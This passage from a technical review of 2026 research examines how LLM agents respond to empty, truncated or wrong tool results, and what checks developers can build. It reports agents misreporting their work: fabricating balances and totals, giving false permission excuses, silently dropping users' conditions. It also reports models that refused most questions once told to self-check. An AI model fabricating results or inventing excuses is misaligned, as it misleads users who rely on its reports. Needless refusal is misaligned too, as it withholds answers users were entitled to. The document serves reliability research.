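Another model sorted the answers into overlapping categories. When the search used a recognised value and returned real records, the models did not deny that the people existed, so the empty results seem to have caused the false denials.

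All the models failed to guess the department names in the earlier experiment, but here they differed widely. One model said in 9 of its 10 loops that no one existed and never hedged, which accounts for about a third of the unhedged denials. Another invented a figure in 8 loops, which accounts for most of the invented figures. One invented answer put the number of engineers at US companies at 5 to 7 million, and another put human resources staff at about 120,000.

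### Repeating the call and trying synonyms

Repeating a search makes sense after a temporary failure but usually wastes a turn after an ordinary empty result. Some models do it anyway. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) counted how often agents made the same call with identical arguments. Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call on 46% of a set of multi-part questions when it planned one step at a time. This rose to 67% when the researchers limited the search tool to returning only the best document, which made empty results more common. When the model planned all its calls in advance and replanned only after a failure, the figure was 14%.

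Most of the other models rarely repeated a search, but GPT-5-mini did so on 40% of the same questions. An application can prevent this by blocking identical searches and showing the model the earlier result again.

Repeating a call that changes something can create a duplicate, as in the earlier booking example. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), checking the external system before each retry reduced such duplicates.

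Trying synonyms works only if the accepted word is close to the user's. In the people search, a model could plausibly try `vp` after `vice_president`. But when Li and colleagues asked for information security staff, one model tried `information security`, `security` and `cybersecurity`, while the nearest value the server accepted was `it`. In three of the seven retry sequences the paper prints, the model sent the same word twice.

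Searching for a synonym can also return the wrong people. If `executive` returns 900 records, only some of them may be for chief executives. The model should check the job titles before assuming that the new term means the same as the old one.

### Dropping a filter

One agent in the same experiment searched for `engineering` twice, removed the department filter and received 42,619,384 records, then tried `technology`. The unfiltered count covered people in every department, so reporting it as the number of engineers would have been badly wrong. The server had processed the request correctly this time, but the effect was the same as if it had silently ignored the filter.

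When a search truly has no matches, the agent has to decide which condition to loosen. *HoosierHelp* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests this decision by having agents search a database of 3,971 social services in Indiana, such as food assistance and legal help, on behalf of simulated users. In half of the 240 conversations, the user's first choice of place, time or way of applying matches nothing. The user would accept an alternative, but mentions it only if the agent asks, after the empty result, whether that condition can change.

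The table shows how often each model recommended exactly the right services.

| Model | First choice available | Alternative needed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | 82.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.3% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 85.0% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 55.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.8% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.2% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.2% | 45.8% |

In one conversation, a user in ZIP code 47448 wanted tax help on a Friday between 12:30 and 2:30 p.m. The search returned no results. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B removed the time from the search and still found nothing, so it replaced the ZIP code with Monroe County and recommended an office there. It made these changes without asking the user, who would have accepted the town of Rising Sun but still needed the Friday slot.

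The agents were already instructed to ask which condition could change and to keep the others, so adding that rule to a prompt is unlikely to be enough. Li, Sun and colleagues list three typical failures: stopping at the empty result, widening the search too far, and losing other conditions on the retry. They do not count how often each occurred. Some of the drop may come from the eight-turn limit, since conversations that needed an alternative were longer and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 7.3 turns in them. The scoring also accepts only one set of services as correct, though a real user might have been happy with another.

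Software that chooses which condition to drop by a mechanical rule often gets it wrong as well. *AWARE-US* (Kurmaz, 2026) tested this on car searches with three models of 8 or 9 billion weights. One method dropped the condition whose removal returned the fewest cars, as long as it returned at least one. It always found a car to recommend. But when a search had four conditions and dropping any of them would have returned a car, it chose the one the user cared about least only 5% to 20% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice.

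When Qwen3-8B instead rated each condition's importance from the user's own words, its score rose from 12.5% to 55%. The other two models gained 5 and 15 points. The drawback was that some searches still ended without a car, including 15% of Qwen3-8B's.

### Using another source or the model's memory

A second source may cover different people, use older data or define "vice president" differently. If the assistant turns to a web search and finds 12 names, the manager needs to know that the names did not come from the company's database. Liu and colleagues apply a similar rule when they grade agents whose essential tool has failed. They fail an agent that works around the problem with other tools and presents the result as complete, but pass one that clearly labels what it could not verify.

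The model's memory is a riskier source, because the user can't check where the answer came from. It may hold a rough figure for the number of engineers in the country, but it has no record of who joined the database last week. Memory is useful for public facts, as long as the answer identifies it as the source.

### Search tools that always return something

Some search tools never return an empty list. They rank everything in the index by similarity to the query and return the top few items, however poor the match. If asked for vice presidents of beekeeping, a people search built this way would return the closest profiles it had.

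*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what happens if such a tool can refuse. The researchers searched an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages for 557 questions, once with the index intact and once with the passages that could answer the question removed. On the questions that had become unanswerable, the tool returned either its usual passages or one of five messages. The table shows how often three of the seven agents answered "unknown" on 257 of these questions.

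| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual passages | 15% | 16% | 1% |
| The passages with a low-confidence warning | 21% | 18% | 2% |
| The bare code `NULL_RESULT` | 83% | 25% | 3% |
| An empty list | 86% | 25% | 2% |
| The code plus an explanation that the index may lack the information | 91% | 34% | 2% |
| The explanation plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 95% | 70% | 6% |

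The warning had little effect, probably because the irrelevant passages were still there to copy from. Adding the advice to the explanation doubled the rate for Haiku. An empty list, which most filtered APIs return when nothing matches, was one of the weaker signals for that model.

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 largely ignored the refusals and answered from memory. After the explanation, Opus answered 46% of the same questions correctly without a supporting passage and gave a wrong or hedged answer on another 46%. These questions were about well-known facts, so answering from memory would probably work less well on a private database. Both models responded better to a sentence in the system prompt telling them to answer "unknown" when they had no evidence, which raised Opus's rate of doing so from 0.4% to 21%. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, almost never gave up. In 72% of its wrong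 answers after a refusal, its reasoning described finding information that the tool had not returned.

In this experiment the researchers knew which questions had no answer in the index, but in real use this has to be detected. A simple detector based on search scores refused only 16% of the unanswerable questions sent by Qwen3-8B, along with 5% of the answerable ones. A language model acting as judge refused 61% of the unanswerable questions but also 28% of the answerable ones. On the other 300 questions, the judge's false refusals cut Haiku's accuracy from 54% to 45% when the answer was in the index. Developers therefore have reason to measure both kinds of mistake before adding such a detector.

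### Asking the user or reporting no result

In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of how agents work with users, an agent that can't complete a task should explain the problem and then request a new goal or suggest alternatives. This is the right response when no match exists. But if the server didn't recognise `vice_president`, the agent would be asking the manager to accept larger companies for no reason. The agent should check that the query worked before it asks the user to compromise.

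The user also has to be able to answer the question. A manager can say whether directors would be acceptable instead, but has no way of knowing which code the API uses for vice presidents.

*AgentHabit* (2026) sorts agents' responses to impossible requests into four types: saying the request is impossible, saying so and offering an alternative, changing the request without saying so, and pretending to have met it. The first two are honest only if the request is impossible.

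Most answers in Li and colleagues' loops included a hedge. In a typical one, a Claude model suggested that the database might have no matching records, might not cover every company, or might need a different department value. The last guess was right, but the model still gave the answer as 0. Such a hedge is better than a flat denial because it warns the user not to rely on the number. But it leaves the problem to someone who can't see the call or the schema, when the agent could have tested the guess itself. If another program reads the answer, it may keep the 0 and discard the warning.

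A more useful report includes the search term: "The database returned nothing for the job level `vice_president`. I couldn't confirm that the database uses that term, so there may be vice presidents I haven't found."

### Fallbacks written into application code

Many fallbacks run without the model choosing them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several that come with popular agent frameworks. A plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit retries a failed tool up to three times, and OpenAI's Agents SDK turns a tool's exception into a message for the model. An empty list with status 200 would not trigger these fallbacks.

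Other code turns a visible failure into an empty result:

```python
try:
    people = search_people(filters)
except Exception:
    people = []
```

*AIRA* (2026) describes the pattern as common in code written by AI tools, which tends to suppress errors and return output that looks successful.

Frameworks can also change the data source. *EffGen* (2026), a framework for small models, tries a tool with similar capabilities when the first one fails. If the payload does not name the tool that supplied the data, the model may attribute the data to the wrong tool.

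Code can also loosen a search openly. *MACS* (2026) describes a shopping assistant that drops optional product specifications, least important first, when it finds fewer than three products. It never raises the user's price limit or includes a brand the user has ruled out, and it always states what it loosened. The fixed order makes the assistant predictable and easy to test, but it will sometimes drop a specification that a customer needed.

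### Finding out why a search is empty

Li and colleagues advise developers to rerun an empty search without the filter to check whether no matching records exist or the server failed to process the query correctly. This is a useful first step, but it isn't enough to tell which is the case.

Suppose the manager asks for vice presidents at companies with 1 to 10 employees, which are rare in this database. The table compares two invented servers. Server A recognises only `vp`, while Server B recognises `vice_president` but has no records that match the request.

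| Check | `seniority` | `employees_range` | Server A | Server B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original search | `vice_president` | `1,10` | 0 | 0 |
| No job level | left out | `1,10` | 40 | 40 |
| Known-valid value | `director` | `1,10` | 3 | 3 |
| Meaningless value | `unspecified_other` | `1,10` | 0 | 0 |
| Original value, wider search | `vice_president` | left out | 0 | 12,900 |
| Known-valid value, wider search | `director` | left out | 31,000 | 31,000 |

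Rerunning the search without the job level filter returns 40 people on both servers. The more people this wider search returns, the less plausible a true absence is. If about 1% of people in the database are vice presidents, the chance of finding none among 40 is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or 67%. Among 1,000 people, it would be 0.004%. Dropping the filter therefore gives strong evidence against a true absence when the wider result is large and the missing group is common, but weak evidence in a narrow search like this one.

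Querying with the known-valid value, ideally one that has returned records before, tests whether the service is running and the job-level filter can find people, but not whether the server recognises `vice_president`.

The meaningless value shows how the server handles unrecognised words. Here both servers return zero for it, so a zero for `vice_president` could mean either that nobody matched or that the server didn't recognise the term. If the server had rejected the meaningless value or returned all 40 people, its zero for `vice_president` would suggest that it had recognised the term and found nobody. The test can't prove that the server failed to recognise `vice_president`.

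The last two rows resolve most of the remaining doubt. Server B returns 12,900 vice presidents without the size filter, so it must recognise the term. Server A returns none, although its database contains 31,000 directors. It either doesn't recognise the term or hides vice presidents from this account, so the assistant should not say that they don't exist.

In practice, the checks could run in this order:

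1. Look for an error that the tool's code may have hidden, and retry if the failure looks temporary.
2. Remove the suspect filter. If the search is still empty, check the other filters, the source and the account's permissions.
3. Try a known-valid value. If it also returns nothing, repeat it in a wider search before blaming the filter.
4. Try a meaningless value. If the server rejects or ignores it, the original zero is probably a true absence.
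5. If the meaningless value also returns zero, run the original value and the known-valid one in a wider search.
6. If the value still looks unrecognised, check the documentation and try two or three alternatives. In this case, `vp` would work on server A. If none works, report that the search could not be completed.

These checks are safe only for searches, because a meaningless value in a booking request could create a real booking. Each check should also test only one parameter, because an API may handle bad values differently in different fields. The commercial people search, for example, returned nothing for an unknown job level but ignored a badly written size range.

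It makes sense to put the checks in application code, since only 11 of the 94 agents with empty results tried again. Code can also leave out `seniority`, which the people-search schema requires the model to supply, if the API itself allows it. The application can save the outcome of the checks for each value and skip most of them next time, repeating them occasionally in case the provider changes its server.

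### When to report a wider search

The 40 people in the second row are evidence about the filter. They are not an answer to the manager's question, and the model may confuse the two if the records arrive as an ordinary tool result. The application can avoid this by returning only the conclusion:

```json
{
  "total": 0,
  "people": [],
  "search_status": "unconfirmed",
  "note": "'vice_president' returned no records in any search, but 'director' did. The server may not recognise it. Do not report that no vice presidents exist."
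}
```

Given the differences between models in Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment, the instruction should probably appear in the system prompt as well.

Sometimes the wider result is worth offering. On server B, there really are no matching records, and the manager might be happy to talk to a director instead. The answer then has to say which condition changed: "There are no vice presidents at companies with 1 to 10 employees in this database. I also searched for directors and found three. Would they be useful?"

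## Whether agents notice wrong data in a successful response

When an API returns plausible but wrong records, an agent can catch the error only by examining the data. Unlike an empty list, such records give no sign that something may have gone wrong.

To notice wrong data, the agent needs an expectation about the value and has to compare the value with it. If they disagree, it also has to decide whether to doubt the tool. Suppose the agent has told the sales manager that 1,284 vice presidents work at companies with 51 to 200 employees, and the manager asks how many of them are at companies with 51 to 100. The answer can't be more than 1,284. If the server returns 3,900, the agent can tell that one of the two counts is wrong, but only if it looks back at the earlier one. If the server returns 700 when the correct count is 520, nothing in the conversation contradicts it, so even a very careful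 agent would report 700.

### A faulty calculator

People who use a calculator usually have a rough idea of the answer. They expect 120 × 131 to be above 10,000 and to end in zero. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models use such expectations. They gave five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 300 short arithmetic problems with a calculator's output. For the faulty version of the output, they replaced a digit, added or removed digits, or flipped the sign.

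With the faulty calculator, accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with the models' best results without a tool. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification for it. A warning that the tool could make mistakes raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model also wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 86% to 89%.

The task was easier when the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's output. When half the outputs were wrong, GPT-4 judged 92% correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly. The larger models rejected most wrong outputs even on problems they couldn't solve, so a rough idea of the answer was often enough to spot an error. They caught far fewer errors when the correct answer was above a million.

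### Explicit errors and plausible wrong values

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) studied agents in the middle of longer tasks. Six models worked on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. The models formed three pairs: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and instruct versions of Qwen3.

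In each of 1,920 trials, the tools either worked normally or failed once, with a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value. To create wrong values, Kraishan's software changed a number by 20% to 60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. Another language model, given no information about whether a fault had occurred, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its judgments matched a human reader's on 86% of a sample. The table leaves out trials in which the planned fault never occurred.

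| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Task ended as in a fault-free run | Same tool called three or more times in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | Not measured |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 21.4% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 12.5% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 22.2% |

Agents reacted to 91.3% of the faults with an error message and to 58.8% of the wrong values. They detected the three error messages at almost the same rate, although the messages called for different responses, which suggests that agents were mostly reacting to the presence of an error message.

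The 58.8% probably overstates how many wrong values the agents caught, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked. If they raised false alarms at the same rate when a value was wrong, they really noticed about 44% of the wrong values:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) = 0.44

A trial counts as a recovery if the environment ends in the same state as in a fault-free run. Two fault-free runs of the same task matched only 63.3% of the time, so the 60.4% recovery rate after a wrong value is within normal variation. Only the missing tool clearly reduced recovery. However, a wrong value can still do harm in a trial that counts as a recovery. For example, an agent might read a wrong account balance and report it to the user, which leaves the account itself unchanged.

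Agents recovered in 55.6% of the trials where they noticed the fault and 55.7% of those where they didn't, but that comparison mixes faults that are easy to notice with faults that are easy to recover from. When Kraishan compared trials with the same fault, agents that noticed it recovered more often, though the link weakened after accounting for differences between models.

The repeated calls are hard to interpret. Agents usually changed the arguments between calls, and fewer than 2% of trials had three identical calls in a row. Kraishan didn't measure repeats in fault-free trials, so some of the calls may be ordinary work, such as looking up three share prices.

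Kraishan also reran the trials for the two Claude variants with an added prompt line that asked the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was what it expected. Detection of wrong values went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The test covered only one instruction and one pair of models, but many developers would probably try something similar first.

### What agents do with truncated data

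Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined the final answers. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, uses real files, databases, a restricted command line and a local web server, so a "permission denied" error comes from the operating system. It has 30 tasks and nine types of fault, and each task includes another way to reach the answer when a tool fails.

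Four agents completed 2,100 runs with a planned fault. They gave a correct answer in 45.6% of the runs and fabricated one in 17.3%. In the other 37.1% they failed honestly, meaning they reported the problem or gave no result. The fabrication rate was 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4, 18.7% for Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B.

A fabricated answer here is any answer that states a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a file. The agent added them correctly but treated them as the whole file, reporting total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750.

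Truncated data of this kind led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs, the highest rate for any fault. Permission errors led to fabrication in 15.3% of runs and to an honest failure in 78.1%. The true fabrication rate for truncated data may be higher, because in 84 of the 307 runs where this fault occurred, it changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If all the fabricated answers came from runs with missing data, the rate in those runs was about 56%.

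In a study by Kaynar and colleagues, the type of fault explained 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%. They conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but most of the variation must come from something else, such as the task.

#### Testing the effect of the payload

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment on 27 of the tasks, in which the researchers made the same tool fail at the same point but changed what it returned.

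| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The rate of honest failure was nearly the same in all three cases. Partial data mainly replaced correct answers with fabricated ones, probably because agents looked elsewhere for the data after a denial but treated partial data as sufficient. The size of the effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated 25% of its answers after partial data and none after a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated 37% and 33%.

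#### Does fabrication come from repeated failure?

Kaynar and colleagues' explanation is that agents accept faulty data the first time they receive it and base their answers on it, which they call silent ingestion. Agents might instead retry a failing call until they run low on steps and then make something up. To test this second explanation, the researchers counted how often agents retried a visibly failing call when the fault was permanent.

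| Retries | Runs | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 45.1% | 20.7% | 34.3% |
| 2 | 84 | 19.0% | 11.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 10.9% | 7.0% | 82.2% |

The table is good evidence that repeated failure doesn't cause most fabrication. It doesn't show that retrying makes agents more honest, because the rows contain different faults. A truncated result never visibly fails, so runs with truncated data tend to fall in the top row. For permission and login errors alone, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

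For truncated and malformed data, Kaynar and colleagues instead counted how often the agent repeated the affected call. The agent repeated it at most once in 91% of these runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. They take this to mean that the agents had accepted the data. That is likely in the runs that ended in fabrication, but in others the agent may have noticed the problem and gone straight to a different source.

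### Errors that common sense could catch

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark built from 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. It uses wrong data that an attentive reader could spot, such as a negative price, a record updated before it was created, or a count of 10 next to an empty list. The paper tests nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

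The table shows the average recovery rate. An agent could recover by retrying, using another tool or, if the task had become impossible, stopping.

| What the tool returned | Fault on the first call only | Fault on every call |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Wrong data and no error | 27.7% | 17.6% |

Faults that occur only on the first call are the better test of whether agents notice a problem, because calling the tool again fixes the fault whether it is an error message or wrong data. The agents knew how to retry, since they recovered from 81.4% of the error messages. They recovered from wrong data only about a third as often, so in most cases they probably didn't see a reason to retry.

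These recovery rates come from runs with a prompt that warned agents about faulty tools. It told them to consider whether the data made sense, and to stop and report the problem if no tool could complete a step. Under the standard prompt, without faults, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.25% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77%. When the first call returned wrong data, those rates fell to 6.75% and 5.75%. Adding the warning raised them to 43.25% and 27.75%.

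In Kraishan's trials, by contrast, asking for a check had no effect. The type of error seems a better explanation for this than the one Kraishan suggests. A check can reveal a negative price, but not a price that is 30% too high if the agent doesn't know roughly what the price should be. The ToolMaze prompt also contained more than a request to check. Kraishan suggests that the warning worked in the calculator test because those models judged one output at a time, while an agent in the middle of a task also has to keep track of a plan. But the warning also helped the ToolMaze agents, which were in the middle of tasks.

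Zhu and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in the size of open-weight models was associated with a gain of 17.9 percentage points in completing fault-free tasks, but only 4.9 points in recovery. The comparison covers only six models from several developers, so size was not the only difference between them.

### Reporting a value despite doubts

An agent can suspect that a value is wrong and report it anyway. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models false results from a web search, a code executor and another language model that summarised documents. Some agents questioned a result in their written reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, but then gave the user the false one, rarely mentioning the conflict.

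The clearest evidence that models trust tools too much comes from the code executor. Four OpenAI models could solve 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems without it. When it returned a wrong number, they adopted that number on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve on their own. The wrong numbers were off by at most a factor of about two, sometimes with the sign reversed. Other models adopted wrong numbers much less often. Gemini 3.7 Flash, for example, did so on only 7% of the problems it could solve.

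It is less clear when an agent should doubt a web search result. On average, the models adopted 68% of plausible false answers, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. Believing a search result over memory is often sensible, because a model's memory goes out of date. The models also adopted unrelated answers, such as "11" as the chancellor's name, 12.6% of the time, which is harder to defend.

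To test more directly whether agents would doubt a result, Dip and colleagues told them it was suspect. The agents had to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions, but the server misapplied the conditions and returned only a total, which was wrong. Software ran extra queries, found an inconsistency and sent a warning. Seven open-weight models still reported the suspect total in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Their average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 when nothing was wrong, and 40% of their wrong answers mentioned the warning.

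The agents seem to have assumed that they had to give a number. When a prompt with a warning also allowed them to answer that the count could not be determined, the share of wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 18.2%. The same permission had almost no effect without a warning, so the improvement required both the warning and the permission.

Too much doubt is also a problem. Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves. Wrong answers fell to 2.5–6.9%, but when the server was working, correct answers fell from 85–99% to 15–29%. The models apparently refused to answer most questions, whether or not anything was wrong. A test with only faulty results would have shown the drop in wrong answers but not the drop in correct ones.

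#### Making the agent look again

Some agents make the comparison only when something forces them to. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 maths problems and made one tool result wrong. Accuracy fell from 100% with working tools to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet.

When the software intercepted each answer and asked the model to reconsider, both models scored 100% again. When checking tools were optional, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, and the models used the tools in only 26 of 109 trials.

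The perfect scores probably overstate how well this would work elsewhere. The problems were easy enough for the models to solve without tools, so on a second look they could reliably work out what the value should be. The fault also affected only one call, and in 11 of the 55 trials with a mandatory check, the model got the correct value by repeating the call. Repeating the call wouldn't help with a server that ignores a filter, because it would return the same wrong count.

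### Whether reasoning helps

The findings of two studies seem to conflict on reasoning. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, the fabrication rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But in Kraishan's trials, reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

The studies compared different things:

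| | Kaynar and colleagues | Kraishan |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The same four agents with and without written reasoning | Reasoning and non-reasoning versions from three model families |
| Faults | Nine types, most with an error message | Four types, three with an error message |
| Measure | Whether the final answer stated a wrong or unsupported value | Whether the agent's words after the fault treated it as a problem |

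Removing written reasoning barely changed the share of correct answers (45.6% and 45.5%), so the extra fabrications replaced responses in which the agents admitted they didn't have the answer. Fabrication rose more when the data was truncated, from 38% to 52%.

Kraishan's non-reasoning models could still write out their thoughts, and the prompt told every model to work step by step. The study therefore compared models with and without an extra thinking phase, and can't show what happens when a model doesn't reason at all. It also counted an agent as missing a fault if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it. A reasoning model may do more of its checking in the thinking phase and say less about it afterwards.

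The reasoning models were 10.4 points more likely to do something different after a fault, but this may not mean that they had noticed it, because an agent that accepted a wrong value and moved on to the next step also counted as doing something different. Recovery rates were about the same for both groups. The detection gap also varied by model family, from 16.6 points for Qwen to 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek, and the DeepSeek difference could easily be due to chance.

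Yang and colleagues' results support the idea that reasoning helps. They compared two sizes of Qwen3 with and without thinking, using only wrong data that came without an error. These are the rates at which the models adopted plausible false results:

| Tool | Qwen3-235B | With thinking | Qwen3-30B | With thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 75.7% | 57.7% | 81.9% | 63.1% |
| Document summaries | 38.6% | 35.5% | 42.2% | 32.5% |
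| Code executor | 37.9% | 19.2% | 52.2% | 39.4% |

Qwen also had the largest gap against reasoning models of any family in Kraishan's trials, so much of the disagreement probably comes from how each study measured noticing. Thinking did not always help in Yang and colleagues' test, however. It made Qwen3-30B slightly more likely to adopt the code executor's errors when those errors were much larger.

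Reasoning can help a model notice wrong data by giving it an expected answer to compare with the tool's output. Qwen3-235B solved 91% of the arithmetic problems without a tool when it used thinking, compared with 69% when it didn't. Reasoning can also introduce errors. In Sun and colleagues' accept-or-reject test, written reasoning lowered GPT-3.5's score from 79% to 70%. When models reasoned in writing, most of their errors came from miscopying the equation and then rejecting a correct output.

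Overall, the evidence favours letting an agent reason before it acts, because the studies that measured final answers found fewer false ones when it did. But reasoning can't replace missing information, and agents in RetryRealistic that reasoned first still fabricated answers in 38.3% of runs with truncated data.

### Results on newer models

The newest models in these experiments are the three GPT-5.6 models that Dip and colleagues tested on the catalogue. The table shows how these models performed without any warning or extra check.

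| Model | Wrong count with a faulty server | Correct count with a working server |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 84.7% |

Sol was the most accurate model when the server worked and the most often wrong when the server returned wrong totals. A model that reliably reports what the server returns will also repeat its mistakes. No model could recount the records, because the server returned only a total, or know the right count from training, because the records were synthetic.

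Newer models also adopt false search results. In a smaller version of Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each did so about half the time, and between 33% and 40% of the time on questions they had answered correctly without searching.

These experiments don't include the stronger models released since. Better general knowledge should help a model notice a wrong chancellor or a negative price, but it is unlikely to help with a plausible but wrong total from a private database, unless the agent also runs another query to check it.

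## What the user is told when a tool returns nothing usable

When a payload contains no usable value, the agent only has to tell the user that the value is missing, which is easier than judging whether a plausible number is wrong. Agents still sometimes fail to do this, and how often depends heavily on their instructions.

### Four answers to one broken payload

Suppose a user asks for a bank balance and the tool returns this:

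```json
{"status": "ok", "data": {"value": "#Zx!!"}}
```

Sethi and colleagues sort the possible answers into four kinds.

| Kind of answer | Example | Gives a value? | Defining feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | "The account service sent back something unreadable, so I don't have your balance." | No | The payload supports the reason given |
| False excuse | "I'm not allowed to look up balances." | No | Nothing in the payload or the tool's description supports the reason |
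| Hedged value | "Your balance seems to be #Zx!!, but that may be an error." | Yes | The answer warns that the value may be wrong |
| Fabrication | "Your balance is $4,182.30." | Yes | The answer contains no warning |

The reply "Your balance is #Zx!!" also counts as a fabrication under this scheme, because it repeats the broken value without a warning. The paper's term for a false excuse is "unfaithful refusal".

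If the user is told that the balance lookup failed, they can try again later or phone the bank. A false excuse about permissions might lead them to request one they already have, while nobody repairs the account service. A user who believes an invented balance may spend money they don't have.

The paper's main measure combines the two kinds that mislead the user:

dishonest rate = (fabrications + false excuses) / all answers after a failed call

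"Dishonest" describes the answer here and does not imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

### The effect of an error signal

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional company systems, such as banking, stock control and flight status. Each question asked for an exact value that only the tool could supply. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model in the study, had to call the tool on its first turn. Every call returned the same unusable payload, so retrying could not help, and the right response was always to tell the user honestly that the tool had not supplied the value.

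The main results cover the 688 questions that asked for something the tool's description said it could provide. For the other 336, a model could truthfully answer that the tool did not cover the request, but the judge model tended to label this answer a false excuse. A human annotator checked ten of those labels and rejected all ten.

The researchers' deployment prompt, written like a company's instructions to its assistant, told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With this prompt, 97 answers (14.10%) were dishonest, of which 96 were fabrications and one was a false excuse. The rate of dishonest answers varied widely with the type of failure.

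| What the tool returned | Status in the payload | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| `[REDACTED]` in place of the value | OK | 45.3% |
| A corrupted value | OK | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | OK | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | OK | 14.0% |
| An empty result | OK | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | OK | 3.5% |
| A server error | Error | 0.0% |
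| A timeout | Error | 0.0% |

The model gave no dishonest answers when the tool reported an error, but an average of 18.8% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the reported status explains almost all of the variation, but the rates for payloads marked OK range from 3.5% to 45.3%, so the content matters too. Among these payloads, the model did worst when something else appeared in place of the value and best when the value was visibly missing. The experiment never tested the same broken content under both statuses, which would have isolated the effect of the status.

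Redacted values account for 39 of the 97 dishonest answers. Some may only have repeated `[REDACTED]`, which counts as a fabrication even though the user can see that the balance is missing. The share of users who would have received a believable false value was therefore probably below 14%, though the paper does not separate repeated placeholders from invented numbers.

Without the instruction to rely on the tool's value, the dishonest rate was 10.17%. Fabrications fell from 96 to 58, but false excuses rose from one to 12. Three other models fabricated more with the instruction than without it, by 6 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, 15 for gpt-oss-20b and 17 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Only one of 5,111 answers gave a hedged value.

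The tools in this study were stubs, small programs that return a prepared response, so the results can't show how often real tools fail in these ways. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from the same family as the main model, and language models tend to favour text that resembles their own. One person checked 30 of the judge's labels and agreed with 94.4% of those on in-scope questions, which is reassuring, though the sample is small.

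### What agent frameworks tell the model

Many developers start from the system prompt that comes with an agent framework. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine production frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result.

They then tested three of these prompts unchanged. The dishonest rate was 24.7% with CrewAI's prompt, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt demands a final answer most firmly, which may explain its higher rate. However, they tested CrewAI and LlamaIndex by replaying a single turn and included the questions outside the tool's scope, whereas they ran smolagents in a live loop on the 688 main questions. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but dishonest answers persisted with all three prompts.

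### A required status line

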